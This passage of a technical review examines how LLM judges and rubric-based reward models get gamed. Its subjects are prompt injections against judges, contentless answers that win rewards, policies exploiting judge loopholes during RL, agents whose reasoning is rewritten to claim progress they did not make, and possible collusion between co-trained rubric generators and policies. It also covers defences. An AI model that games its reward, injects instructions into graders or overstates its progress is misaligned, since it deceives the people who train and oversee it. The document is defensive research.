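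| OpenChat-3.5 | 12.9% | 3.3% | 7.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5.0% | 39.2% | 27.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 37.5% | 96.3% | 49.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.7% | 0.0% | 73.3% |

No template was safest for every judge or against every attack. Arena-Hard was the best of the three for Llama and the worst for Mistral. Moving Mistral from the short template to Arena-Hard raised its failure rate from 37.5% to 96.3% under this attack but lowered it from 40.8% to 1.7% under another. Averaged over three attacks, Llama's failure rate ranged from 1% to 43%, which roughly matches the survey's 40 points.

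These rates include mistakes that the judge would have made without an attack, so part of the difference between templates may be ordinary error.

Li and colleagues also tuned their own template. It beat the existing ones for Qwen and Mistral but not for OpenChat, the judge they had tuned it on, though they report that it was consistently better. For OpenChat, its average failure rate was 6.1%, compared with 2.1% for the Arena-Hard template and 3.1% for the Google Vertex template. This may be because they tuned it on only one attack and one language pair.

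The result is a concern for steered reward models because part of the judge's prompt changes with every request. If changing the fixed template can have this much effect, changing the rubric or retrieved passages might too. Li and colleagues varied only the template, so a developer would have to test this separately.

A judge that checks criteria accurately can still be easy to manipulate. Mahmoud and colleagues used GPT-OSS-120B as the strong judge in their rubric experiments, but it was among the more vulnerable of the ten models in another test by Li and colleagues. Injections raised its score for poor answers in 92% of cases, and by about 2.6 points out of 10 on average, after adjusting for changes in the answer's quality. One attack raised it by 8.6 points. GPT-5's scores rose in 83% of cases, but by only 1.2 points on average. The study counts any rise as a success, so the size of the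 rise is more informative than how often it happens.

Judges were easier to attack on open-ended work, where developers rely on them most. When judges compared two answers, they failed to choose the better one in 62% to 74% of cases for summaries and generated code, compared with 28% to 31% for logic, mathematics and factual recall.

### Defences against injected instructions

Li and colleagues tested eight defences on machine translation, five of which are shown in the table. For the two filters, the last column gives the share of harmless answers they let through. For the others, it measures how far the judge's normal scores stayed the same.

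| Defence | Attacks that still succeeded | Normal judging preserved |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 60% | 100% |
| Breaking words into unusual pieces | 17% | 30% |
| Screening by another language model | 27% | 67% |
| Filtering out improbable text | 28% | 43% |
| Marking where the answer begins and ends | 61% | 93% |
| Repeating the judge's instructions after the answer | 64% | 92% |

The defences that left normal judging mostly intact had no effect on the attacks. Marking boundaries had helped prompt optimisers and some assistants with stored memories, but it didn't help these judges. The screening model offered the best compromise, but it blocked a third of harmless answers. A reward model that did this would fail to reward many good answers. The attackers didn't adapt to the defences, so attack success rates could be higher in practice.

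Several different judges voting together may resist attacks better than one judge. In Maloyan and Namiot's study, attacks on a committee of seven models with mixed architectures succeeded 10% to 19% of the time. Using such a committee in training, though, would require running seven models for every verdict.

### Answers with no content

An answer can also fool a judge without looking like an attack. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, discovered this weakness when one of their training runs collapsed. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B, compared each answer with a reference solution and rewarded matches. During the run, the policy's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, and its KL divergence from the starting model rose sharply. The policy had stopped solving problems and wrote only a short phrase of the kind that introduces a solution, which the judge kept marking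 as correct.

The researchers then gave ten such empty answers, either punctuation or opening phrases, to a range of judges on five sets of questions. None of the answers contains a solution, so the false-positive rate should be zero.

| Judge | Average false-positive rate | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
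| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| OpenAI o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained as a judge | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained as a judge with added contentless answers | 0.1% | 2.9% |

The last row shows the researchers' remedy. They added 20,000 answers, each cut off after the first sentence and labelled as wrong, to 160,000 existing judging examples. None of the added answers matched the ten test answers, so the judge had learned something more general than a list of banned phrases. A 32-billion-parameter version had a worst case of 5.4%.

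Most of the improvement came from ordinary training as a judge, which lowered the average from 12.6% to 1.1%. The added examples mattered more for the worst case, which is important because a policy can game the judge through a single weakness. They had little effect on normal judging. Agreement with human graders, measured by Cohen's kappa (where 1 is perfect), was 0.90 with them and 0.91 without.

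Asking a judge to reason step by step and taking the majority of five votes are common ways to improve it, but they didn't reliably reduce false positives. They lowered Qwen2.5-72B's average false-positive rate from 67% to 51% but raised Qwen2.5-7B's from 13% to 40%. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the models with 32 and 72 billion parameters accepted more contentless answers than those with 7 to 14 billion, which combined low false-positive rates with good accuracy.

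Leaving the question out of the judge's prompt helped a great deal in mathematics. On one set of school problems, the rate at which Qwen2.5-72B was fooled fell from 88% to zero. It fell only from 62% to 50% on general reasoning questions, where a judge often needs the question to decide whether an answer is right.

Some newer judges still have this problem. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tested two recent Qwen models on 14 types of worthless answer. Qwen3.8-27B accepted almost none of them. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B also rejected nearly all of them, but it accepted one type on 85% of problems.

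### Which weakness a policy finds first

A judge may accept many worthless answers that a policy never writes. Lyu and colleagues therefore combine the judge's false-positive rate with the policy's habits in a measure called exposure:

exposure = N · p · FPR

N is the number of responses the policy generates per training step, p is the share of them that show a given pattern, and FPR is the judge's false-positive rate for that pattern. The result is the expected number of undeserved rewards per step when training begins.

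Suppose a policy writes 256 responses per step, 4% of them show a given pattern, and the judge accepts that pattern 60% of the time. The exposure, or expected number of rewarded responses per step, is 256 × 0.04 × 0.6, or about 6. If the judge accepts another pattern 95% of the time but the policy produces it in only 0.3% of responses, the exposure is about 0.7. An audit of the judge alone would rank the second pattern as the greater danger.

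To test the measure, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with GRPO on mathematics problems, with a judge as the only source of reward. They first fine-tuned the policy on its own correct answers, after replacing some with worthless ones. Each of the 14 patterns made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the examples, and the researchers rotated these shares between runs so that a pattern's frequency didn't depend on how readily judges accepted it. They counted a pattern as exploited once the share of wrong answers of that type accepted by the judge had risen by at least 5 percentage points in two successive tests.

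The policy exploited a planted pattern in 12 of the 33 main runs that had them. In all 12, it first exploited the pattern with the highest exposure. That pattern had the highest false-positive rate in only 6 of the 12 runs and was the one the policy produced most often in only 2, and in 5 runs neither was true.

The researchers suggest that a pattern takes over after collecting a certain number of rewards, and the one that collects them fastest gets there first. Each exploited pattern had earned between 234 and 804 rewards by then. A formula fitted to the 12 runs gives the approximate step at which exploitation starts:

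log(step) = 5.64 − 1.03 · log(exposure)

The formula gives roughly step 45 for an exposure of 6 and about step 144 for an exposure of 1.92, the lowest of any exploited pattern in the main runs. Training lasted 300 steps, so 1.92 may not be a safe limit for a longer run, where rarer patterns would have more time to collect rewards.

Six further runs tested exposure more strictly. Each began with only two planted patterns, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the fine-tuning examples. The researchers chose them so that exposure predicted the policy would exploit one pattern, while either the false-positive rate or the policy's habits predicted the other. In one run, the judge accepted the first pattern 61% of the time and the second 90%, but the first had an exposure of 3.3 and the second 1.4. The policy exploited the first. Exposure predicted the right pattern in all six runs, and exploitation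 began within the range of steps the researchers had recorded beforehand.

Blocking a known weakness did little to prevent exploitation. In each of four repeat runs, a simple rule rejected one pattern. When the rule blocked the pattern that the policy had exploited before, the policy exploited another instead, starting only 10 to 20 steps later than before. In three of the four runs, exposure correctly predicted which pattern the policy would exploit. It does not predict what happens later in training, when the policy may switch to a pattern that the judge accepts more readily.

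Difficulty mattered as much as exposure. All the exploitation happened on hard problems, and on easy ones even patterns with exposures up to 9.4 didn't spread. GRPO's arithmetic offers an explanation. In a group of eight answers of which the judge accepts a share q, each accepted answer has an adjusted score of

√(7(1 − q) / (8q))

The adjusted score is 1.9 if the judge accepts 20% of the answers, as on the hard problems, and 0.7 if it accepts 64%, as on the easy ones. A worthless answer therefore gains most when honest attempts usually fail. However, the hard and easy problems came partly from different sources, which may explain some of the difference.

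A judge's overall accuracy was a poor predictor of whether policies would exploit it. One judge classified 97.9% of the policy's ordinary answers correctly, compared with 93.3% for the model it was built from. On hard problems, policies exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs and the original model in one run. The false-positive rate alone was nearly as good as exposure at predicting which patterns a policy would exploit at all (0.937 against 0.974, where 0.5 is chance). Exposure's main advantage is in predicting which pattern a policy will exploit first.

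The study's largest limitation is that it planted the patterns it tested. Before fine-tuning, only 19 of the policy's 174,760 responses showed any of the 14 patterns. Even if a judge had accepted them all, the exposure would have been below 0.03, about 70 times lower than for any pattern exploited first. Three runs without planted patterns showed no exploitation. The study also covers only one small policy, one kind of mathematics problem and patterns that researchers already knew about.

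Still, Zhao and colleagues' policy found an answer with no content that nobody had planted. Many honest solutions begin with a similar phrase, so the policy may only have had to stop early. A developer can measure exposure before training by testing the judge and sampling the policy. Lyu and colleagues used 4,000 samples, about 5% of the responses in one run.

Exposure also affects how to interpret the injection studies. A deliberate attacker writes the injection every time, so only the judge's weakness matters. But a policy in training may never write an elaborate injection, in which case exposure is zero even if the judge would always accept one.

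### Convincing accounts of failed work

When the policy is an agent that carries out tasks, the judge often reads the agent's stated reasoning alongside its actions. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) tests what happens when that reasoning misdescribes the work. The researchers collected 800 records of agents using websites, including screenshots and actions. A language model rewrote the reasoning at each step and left everything else unchanged, so only the rewriting could change the verdict.

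They rewrote agents' reasoning in two ways and tested nine judges on the results. One kind of rewrite changed only the tone, for instance to sound more confident or more careful. The other added false claims, such as reports of progress that the agent hadn't made or website faults that hadn't occurred. In one example, an agent picked the wrong check-in date for a hotel, and they rewrote its reasoning to say that the system had confirmed the right one. The judge changed its verdict from failure to success, although the record of the agent's actions still showed the error.

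False claims of progress raised the false-positive rate the most, by 20 to 30 percentage points for GPT-4o and GLM-4.1V, while a confident tone added 5 to 10 points. The paper's summary gives the increase as "up to 90%", which is a relative figure. For GPT-4o, the rate rose by 27 points, from about 29% of failed tasks to 56%. Relative figures can also make a robust judge look weak. Under one kind of false claim, o4-mini's rate more than doubled, but only from about 6% to 14%.

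In a smaller test, the researchers gave two agents the same 50 web tasks and told one to report problems plainly and the other to play them down. The two succeeded about equally often, but the judges overestimated the success rate of the agent that played problems down by 20 to 23 percentage points.

Warning the judges not to trust the agent's reasoning reduced the effect of false progress claims from 27 points to 18 for GPT-4o and from 7.5 to 3 for o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4. A list of key requirements for each task helped only some judges. GPT-4o was also misled when it read written descriptions instead of screenshots, so poor image recognition doesn't fully explain the effect. Brown and colleagues' judges similarly deferred to an unsupported note after checking the work themselves.

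Hiding the reasoning from the judge prevents this kind of manipulation entirely, but the judge then accepts fewer real successes. For o4-mini, the share accepted fell by about 13 points. The stronger warnings caused a similar drop, which suggests that they make a judge stricter without making it much better at telling real progress from invented progress.

The researchers did not train an agent on these verdicts. If someone did, some of the agent's ordinary progress reports would be too optimistic by chance and could score higher than honest ones, so the agent would not need to invent an elaborate deception.

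## Components trained together, and checks on the whole system

When a developer trains the criteria generator alongside the policy, the generator learns from what the policy writes, so the policy affects the criteria as well as the answers. Sometimes one model writes both the criteria and the answers.

Developers train the rubric generator and the policy together because a fixed rubric stops being useful once every answer in a group meets every criterion. The scores are then equal, and GRPO gets no training signal from them. *EvoLM* (2026) found that alternating between training the generator and training the policy produced a better policy than finishing the generator first. *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026) found that further training on answers from an outdated policy could make the generator worse.

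The risk is that the generator and the policy collude, even without intent, by converging on criteria that the policy can meet without giving better answers. If a developer rewarded the generator whenever the policy scored well, the generator could earn that reward by writing criteria that any answer meets. Shan and Shao warn more generally that coupled updates can create feedback loops and let criteria drift.

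Three designs from 2026 instead reward the generator for criteria that separate answers. Suppose all four answers to a medical question meet an easy criterion. They all score 1, so the standard deviation is 0 and the generator gets no reward. But if two of the four happen to open with a question, the criterion "opens with a question", which has nothing to do with medicine, gives scores of 1, 1, 0 and 0. The standard deviation is then 0.5, the highest possible.

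A generator therefore needs an anchor, an outside standard that rules out arbitrary criteria. When questions have known answers, the answer key can be the anchor. In *Reinforcing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Self-Evolving Rubrics*, Sheng, Ma and colleagues (2026) accept a criterion for a policy's reasoning only if meeting it has a correlation above 0.2 with reaching the right final answer. Open-ended requests have no answer key, so the three designs rely on weaker anchors.

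| Design | What learns | What stays fixed | Guard against easy criteria | Guard against arbitrary criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EvoRubrics | Policy and generator, with separate trainable weights | Judge, prepared rubrics | Scores must differ between answers | Match with prepared rubrics, and better answers under them |
| EvoRubric | One model in both roles | Judge, base rubrics, validity checker | Criteria must separate answers | Validity check, and agreement between rubrics |
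| RACE | One model in both roles | Judge | Rubrics must separate saved pairs of answers | Agreement with the old rubric's ranking |

None of the three studies tested for collusion.

### EvoRubrics: a generator tied to prepared rubrics

Ding, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *EvoRubrics*, add two small sets of trainable weights to one frozen model, one set for the policy and one for the generator. At each step the policy writes several answers, the generator writes several rubrics, and a fixed judge, DeepSeek-V3.2, scores every answer against every rubric. The policy's reward is its average over all the rubrics, which limits the effect of a single odd one. The generator's reward has four equal parts:

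reward = ¼ · (spread + diversity + match + usefulness)

Spread is the standard deviation from the example above. Diversity measures how much the criteria differ in meaning. Match is the judge's rating of how closely the new rubric resembles one prepared in advance. For usefulness, the policy revises its answers using the new rubric, and the generator's reward is how much their scores on the prepared rubric improve. "Opens with a question" would score well on spread but should score poorly on match and usefulness.

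The researchers also trained a version without the prepared rubrics. It drops the match term and measures usefulness on the generator's own rubric. The arbitrary criterion earns reward twice there. Two of the four answers fail it at first, but all four can pass after revision, so the average score can rise from 0.5 to 1.

The table gives results for the 4-billion-parameter model. The first row shows the model just before reinforcement learning. MT-Bench scores run from 1 to 10.

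| Training | HealthBench (hard part) | RaR-Medicine | MT-Bench, first turn | FollowBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 23.8% | 45.7% | 7.50 | 38.8% |
| Fixed prepared rubrics | 27.8% | 42.2% | 6.04 | 32.5% |
| EvoRubrics | 36.6% | 60.5% | 7.74 | 53.9% |
| EvoRubrics without prepared rubrics | 34.0% | 41.7% | 6.55 | 34.5% |

Without the anchor, the policy kept most of its gain on HealthBench, the source of its training requests, but fell below its starting point on the other three tests. Ding, Huang and colleagues conclude that joint training still works without outside supervision, but on these figures it works only close to the training data.

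The missing anchor may not explain the whole loss, because fixed prepared rubrics alone caused similar drops. The experiment also changed two terms at once, and the researchers ran each version only once. DeepSeek-V3.2 was the judge in both training and evaluation, so part of every gain may come from answers that suit that judge.

The unanchored generator also became better than the anchored one on safety but worse on instruction following. Its rubrics picked the better answer in 54% of RubricBench's safety pairs, compared with 35% for the anchored generator, and in 45% of the instruction-following pairs, compared with 60%. The researchers attribute this to the emphasis on safety in the medical training data. They name shared bias and exploitation of the learned reward as risks for future work.

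### EvoRubric: one model for answers and criteria

*EvoRubric* (Guan, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a separate project with a nearly identical name, uses one model to write both answers and rubrics. For each request, the model writes eight answers, reads them, and writes four rubrics meant to capture differences that the existing criteria miss. The system keeps up to ten of the new criteria per request for later use. The base rubrics, which the same model wrote before training, stay fixed, as do the judge (GPT-OSS-120B) and the validity checker (a frozen copy of the original model).

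The generator's reward is roughly

reward = agreement + validity + discrimination − penalties

Agreement measures how strongly one rubric's scores correlate with the average of the other rubrics' scores for the same request. Validity is the share of criteria that pass the checker, and discrimination rewards criteria that distinguish between the answers. The penalties discourage long rubrics and rubrics with too many criteria.

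Discrimination works against easy criteria, and the system deletes stored criteria once every answer meets them. The checker is the main guard against arbitrary criteria. For example, it rejects false claims and demands for a length or style that the request doesn't support. Agreement is a weaker guard, since one model wrote all four rubrics and can make the same mistake in each. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that consensus "does not establish correctness". The base rubrics aren't part of the generator's reward, but they are part of the policy's, so the policy still has to meet them if the new criteria go wrong.

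Removing the checker lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's HealthBench score by only two points, from 45.1 to 43.1. On LLMEval-Med, a Chinese medical benchmark, the score fell from 53.8 to 47.8, below the untrained model's 49.3. These are averages of three runs. A developer who looked only at HealthBench might have concluded that the checker made little difference.

Three annotators also inspected the stored criteria for 20 medical requests after each of four passes through the training data. The table gives the share they found invalid.

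| Version | Pass 1 | Pass 2 | Pass 3 | Pass 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the checker | 1.1% | 2.0% | 4.5% | 5.1% |
| Without the checker | 12.1% | 24.2% | 33.1% | 39.1% |

The share of invalid criteria rose even with the checker, though only from 2 criteria to 8. The generator may have learned what a fixed checker misses, or bad criteria may have accumulated in the store. The audit can't distinguish between these explanations, but it still comes closest among these studies to measuring collusion.

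Guan and colleagues never removed the base rubrics, so nobody knows how much the system's stability depends on them. Replacing them with expert-written rubrics made little difference (44.6 on HealthBench). The final evaluation used Claude Sonnet 4.6, which is from a different model family than the policy and the training judge, so the gains are less likely to reflect only the training judge's biases. The human evaluation was less conclusive. In a blind comparison on 50 medical requests, raters preferred EvoRubric's answer 21 times and preferred the answer from a policy whose rubrics came from a separate, untrained generator 14 times, a difference that chance could produce.

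### RACE: a generator tied to its own past

*Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents RACE, which also uses one model as both policy and generator but trains the two roles in turn. The judge is a small frozen model, Qwen3-1.7B. When too many groups of answers get high and nearly equal scores, RACE switches from training the policy to training the generator.

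For that training it saves pairs from requests where the answers varied but the scores hardly did. Each pair holds the answers that scored highest and lowest under the old rubric. The generator then earns

reward = m_new / max(|m_old|, 0.05), limited to between −1 and 1

where m is the score of the formerly higher answer minus that of the other. Suppose the old rubric gave 0.82 and 0.80, so m_old is 0.02. A new rubric that gives 0.84 and 0.80 earns 0.04 / 0.05 = 0.8. One that gives 0.80 and 0.84 earns −0.8, even if the old ranking was wrong.

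Easy criteria earn nothing here because they produce no margin. Only the ranking under the previous rubric guards against arbitrary criteria, and if that ranking was arbitrary, the new rubric reproduces it. Near-ties like the one in the example made up only about 5% of pairs, but a confident mistake carries over in the same way. A poisoned rubric could still affect later rubrics after its removal, though nobody has tried this.

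The ablations changed how RACE selects training data and when it switches between roles, but left the judge and the old ranking in place. Throughout training, every answer scored at least 0.8 in about three-quarters of the groups. Chen, Jiang and colleagues take high, equal scores as a sign that the policy had outgrown its criteria, but easy criteria or a lenient judge would produce the same scores. Full collusion is unlikely, because RACE's policy averaged 73.0% on eight outside benchmarks, compared with 71.3% for EvoLM's fixed schedule, and collusion wouldn't help a policy solve mathematics problems or write working code. Those benchmarks provide little evidence about advice or explanations, where developers need rubrics most.

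### Faults that separate tests miss

A developer could test the generator, the judge and the retriever one at a time and still end up with a bad policy. In the RACE study, a scalar reward model, Skywork-RM-V2, scored 86.4% on RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models, compared with 49.2% for RACE's rubrics. But the policy trained with Skywork was the weakest of all those compared, averaging 63.5%. The rubric methods used a very small judge, which probably lowered their benchmark scores, and the baseline results came from earlier work. The case shows only that a high benchmark score doesn't guarantee good training.

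A component test holds the rest of the system fixed, but during training the policy produces answers that the test didn't contain, and a generator that is also being trained produces new criteria for them. Some methods assume that the other component stays fixed. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trains a generator and a judge in turn, and first stabilises the judge under fixed rubrics because learning is less reliable when both change at once. A judge's false-positive rate may also change with the criteria, so a developer who audits how often the judge accepts worthless answers would have to repeat the audit as the generator changes.

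Averages can also hide a fault. Suppose a judge agrees with people on 83% of pairs, and a developer tests an edited rubric on 1,000 labelled pairs, of which 20 (2%) come from one domain. The edit lowers agreement in that domain by 28 points, about the worst preference drift that Ding, Pang and colleagues measured, and changes nothing elsewhere. The total falls by

0.02 × 28 = 0.56 points

The standard error, the typical size of chance variation in such a result, is

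√(0.83 × 0.17 / 1,000) ≈ 0.012, or 1.2 points

The fall is half the size of the noise. Testing both rubrics on the same 1,000 pairs removes some of the noise, but a real edit changes verdicts in both directions across the whole test, so a net loss of about six pairs is easy to overlook. Reporting the 20 pairs separately helps only a little, because the before-and-after difference then has an error of about 14 points.

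On a separate sample of 100 pairs from the domain, agreement falls from about 83% to 55%. That drop of about 28 points is more than four times the error on the difference, which is about 6 points even if the developer draws a new sample each time.

Checking fifty domains with 100 pairs each requires 5,000 labeled pairs. If the developer investigates every drop of more than two standard errors, about one domain per round will raise a false alarm. Samples of this size also reveal only large faults. The median drop in that study was 4.6 points, and detecting it at two standard errors would take roughly 600 pairs per domain. The people who edit rubrics shouldn't see the sample, because a hostile editor could tune a rubric to pass the check.

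The most direct check of the whole system is to train a small policy with the complete reward and have people, or judges not used in training, grade its answers. This requires a training run for each major change. A small policy may also fail to expose a weakness that a larger one would.

### What official guidance names

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a widely used classification of attacks on AI. The current edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, March 2025), sorts attacks by what the attacker controls, such as training data, outside documents or the model itself. Those categories fit poisoned comparisons, planted web pages and a corrupted judge model from a supplier.

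The NIST (2025) taxonomy covers reward models only indirectly. It shows reward modelling as a training stage in a diagram and warns that poisoning can affect reinforcement learning from human feedback, but its chart of attacks on generative AI has no class for reward models or judges. It mentions a judge only as a tool for automated attack testing.

In *Development-time threats*, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a nonprofit that writes security guidance, lists reward functions and human feedback datasets as things to protect. It advises developers to keep a history of every version, restrict access, compare what is running with the approved version, and have different people write, review and deploy changes. The passage doesn't mention judges or rubrics, but in a steered reward model the rubric is part of the reward function. OWASP also advises developers to protect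 retrieval stores as they protect training data, because both control what a model does.

### Controls that span components

The first three of the four controls in the table follow the official advice. The fourth goes further, since NIST warns only that a detector may fail in the same cases as the model it monitors.

| Control | Main cost | Tested on a steered reward model? |
|---|---|---|
| Recording where data came from | Storage, and work to trace copies | No |
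| Reviewing changes to rubrics and profiles | Staff time and slower updates | No, but a model reviewer failed a related test |
| Limiting who can write to each store | Less convenience for staff and users | No |
| Judges from different model families | Several times as many model calls | Yes against gaming, no against poisoning |

OWASP's *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning* recommends tracking the origin of data and every later change to it. For a steered reward model, the record would have to link each score to the rubric, retrieved passages and profile entries behind it. If a source turned out to be bad, the developer could find the scores it had affected and decide whether to retrain the policy. The record doesn't show whether the source was right, and neither does a cryptographic hash, the short file fingerprint that NIST recommends for checking downloads. A hash reveals changes made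 to a dataset after publication, but not poisoning by the publisher beforehand.

Review works best on things that seldom change, such as the judge's instructions, the base rubrics and the generator's own reward. EvoRubric writes four rubrics for each of 3,000 requests on each of four passes, or 48,000 in a run, and no team can approve them all before they are used. Comparing the generator with an approved version doesn't help either, because its weights are supposed to change. Staff can freeze and check the anchors, then read a sample of criteria during training, as the annotators did. They shouldn't leave this to a language model alone, because the model reviewer in Ding, Pang and colleagues' study favoured the hostile rubrics. A developer could ask users to confirm new profile entries, but frequent requests would annoy people and many would approve without reading.

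Access limits work best against insiders and suppliers. Someone who edits rubrics doesn't need to change the validation data, and the policy can be trained without write access to the retriever's store. The limits are harder to apply to users, who must be able to change their own profiles, and to retrievers that search the web, where anyone can publish a page. When one model writes both answers and criteria, no access rule can separate the two roles, so the developer has to rely on fixed anchors instead.

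The best-supported check is to use judges from different model families. Mahmoud and colleagues' panel caught undeserved credit that the training judge had missed, and using a panel only for periodic tests keeps the cost down. But judges from different companies can share biases, and they will all err if they read the same poisoned rubric or false document. A useful second judge therefore needs its own criteria and evidence as well as different weights. Repairs to one component, such as rewriting a rubric or merging two judges, don't provide that independence.
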